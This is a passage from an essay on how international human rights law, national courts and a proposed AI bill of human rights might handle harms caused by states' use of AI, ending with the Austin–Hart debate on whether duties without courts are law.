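Regional human rights courts can judge only states that have accepted their authority. If Britain or France had ordered the shutdown, the relatives could apply to the European Court of Human Rights, but they would first have to go through that country's courts and then prove that the patients were within the state's jurisdiction. The Inter-American Commission can examine petitions against the United States, even though the Inter-American Court cannot judge it. In 2020 the commission found the United States responsible for abuses against Djamel Ameziane, an Algerian held at Guantánamo. Unlike the patients, Ameziane had been in American custody, and the commission's findings are recommendations.

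The relatives could not rely on the ICCPR directly in an American court, because the United States declared when it ratified the treaty that courts cannot apply its main articles without further legislation. They could try to sue the government for negligence. The law that permits such suits excludes claims "arising in a foreign country", and in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* in 2004 the Supreme Court applied this to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials planned the act in the United States. In *Wieder*, by contrast, the Strasbourg court looked at where British officials had acted.

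The journalist whose messages State A collected would have different problems. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to foreign surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the government would intercept their own messages. In 2020 it said that foreigners outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. Biden's 2022 order created a special review court for complaints about surveillance, but only for people from countries that the government designates, and the court does not tell them whether anyone spied on them. The first countries designated were European. The EU's Court of Justice had struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States, and American companies wanted a replacement, which gave the EU much more bargaining power than State B has.

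A claim would be no easier to pursue in a Chinese court. Chinese law bars administrative courts from reviewing acts of state in fields such as defense and foreign affairs, and the courts are under the Communist Party's leadership.

State B's own courts may be the most practical choice, at least against the company. The company has contracts and probably assets in the country, and a negligence claim does not depend on the human rights treaties. The company would argue that it was obeying an order. A suit against State A would have to overcome state immunity, the rule that generally protects states from one another's courts. National courts have disagreed about how immunity applies to remote digital harm. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a claim that Ethiopia had put spyware on a man's computer in Maryland, because part of the wrongdoing took place abroad. In 2022 an English judge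 let a Saudi dissident sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones in London.

### An AI bill of human rights

A new text could fill some of the gaps. Shany welcomes resolution 63/15 but says it "falls short in several ways", and he has proposed an international AI bill of human rights. In a white paper on the bill, he discusses the concern that lawyers may overload existing rights by stretching them to cover AI, since states created those rights for other purposes. He also thinks existing law does not fully capture the peculiarities of AI systems, such as "black boxes" whose decisions nobody can explain and the absence of a human being. According to a University of Oxford summary, the bill would clarify the duties of companies and regulators, and safeguards may be too expensive or impossible to add later.

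The journalist could gain a good deal from the bill. The right to privacy lets her argue that State A should not have read her messages, but it does not clearly entitle her to know why a model flagged her or to have a person reconsider the result. Shany has argued elsewhere for a right to a human decision. If the bill included that right, the journalist could ask for a human decision even where the search was lawful.

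The bill would help less with dominance. It would benefit people abroad only if it said that it protected them, and the states that dispute whether the ICCPR protects people abroad would raise the same dispute about the bill. The bill would also need a complaints procedure, which those states could decline to join. According to the University of Oxford, the aim is "certainly not to stop the advancements of AI", so State A could accept every right in the bill and remain far ahead in AI.

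But a bill need not start as a treaty. Shany's paper cites the General Assembly's 2022 resolution recognising a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment. The resolution was not binding, but 161 states voted for it, none voted against and eight, including China, abstained. Three years later the International Court of Justice, in its climate opinion, called the right essential for the enjoyment of other human rights. An AI bill that passed by 79 votes to 57 would be unlikely to gain similar recognition.

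### Whether a duty without a court is law

If no court can hear a claim from the patients' relatives, a skeptic may say that State A has no legal duty to them. The English philosopher John Austin argued in 1832 that law consists of a sovereign's commands backed by the threat of punishment. Since no sovereign rules over states, he considered international law a kind of morality.

H. L. A. Hart, another English legal philosopher, replied in 1961 that this confuses having an obligation with being likely to suffer for breaking it. Governments treat international rules as binding, criticize one another for breaches and defend themselves in legal terms. The United States did so when it told the International Court of Justice what Article 2(1) of the ICCPR means. It would have had no reason to argue about the wording of a rule it did not regard as law. The court also treats a state's consent to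 be sued as separate from its duty to obey the law, so withdrawing that consent in 1985 did not release the United States from any duty.

Much international law works without courts because states comply so that others will do the same. A government protects foreign diplomats partly because it has its own diplomats abroad. Human rights law lacks most of this pressure. State B would put no pressure on State A by mistreating its own patients in response to the hospital shutdown, and the law forbids it to retaliate by violating the basic rights of State A's citizens. It could suspend some other duty it owes State A, such as one under a tax treaty, but it depends on State A's software and would hesitate to do even that.

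The lack of a court matters most where the rule itself is in dispute. A state clearly may not kill a dissident by tampering with her insulin pump, but it is much less clear whether a tax demand backed by a threat to end cloud contracts is coercion, or whether an unsafe export brings a patient within State A's jurisdiction. Without a ruling, State A can keep acting on its own answer. The skeptic is wrong to infer that State A owes nothing, but State B still has to persuade other governments to accept its reading of the law, and so far they have mostly avoided taking a position on it.
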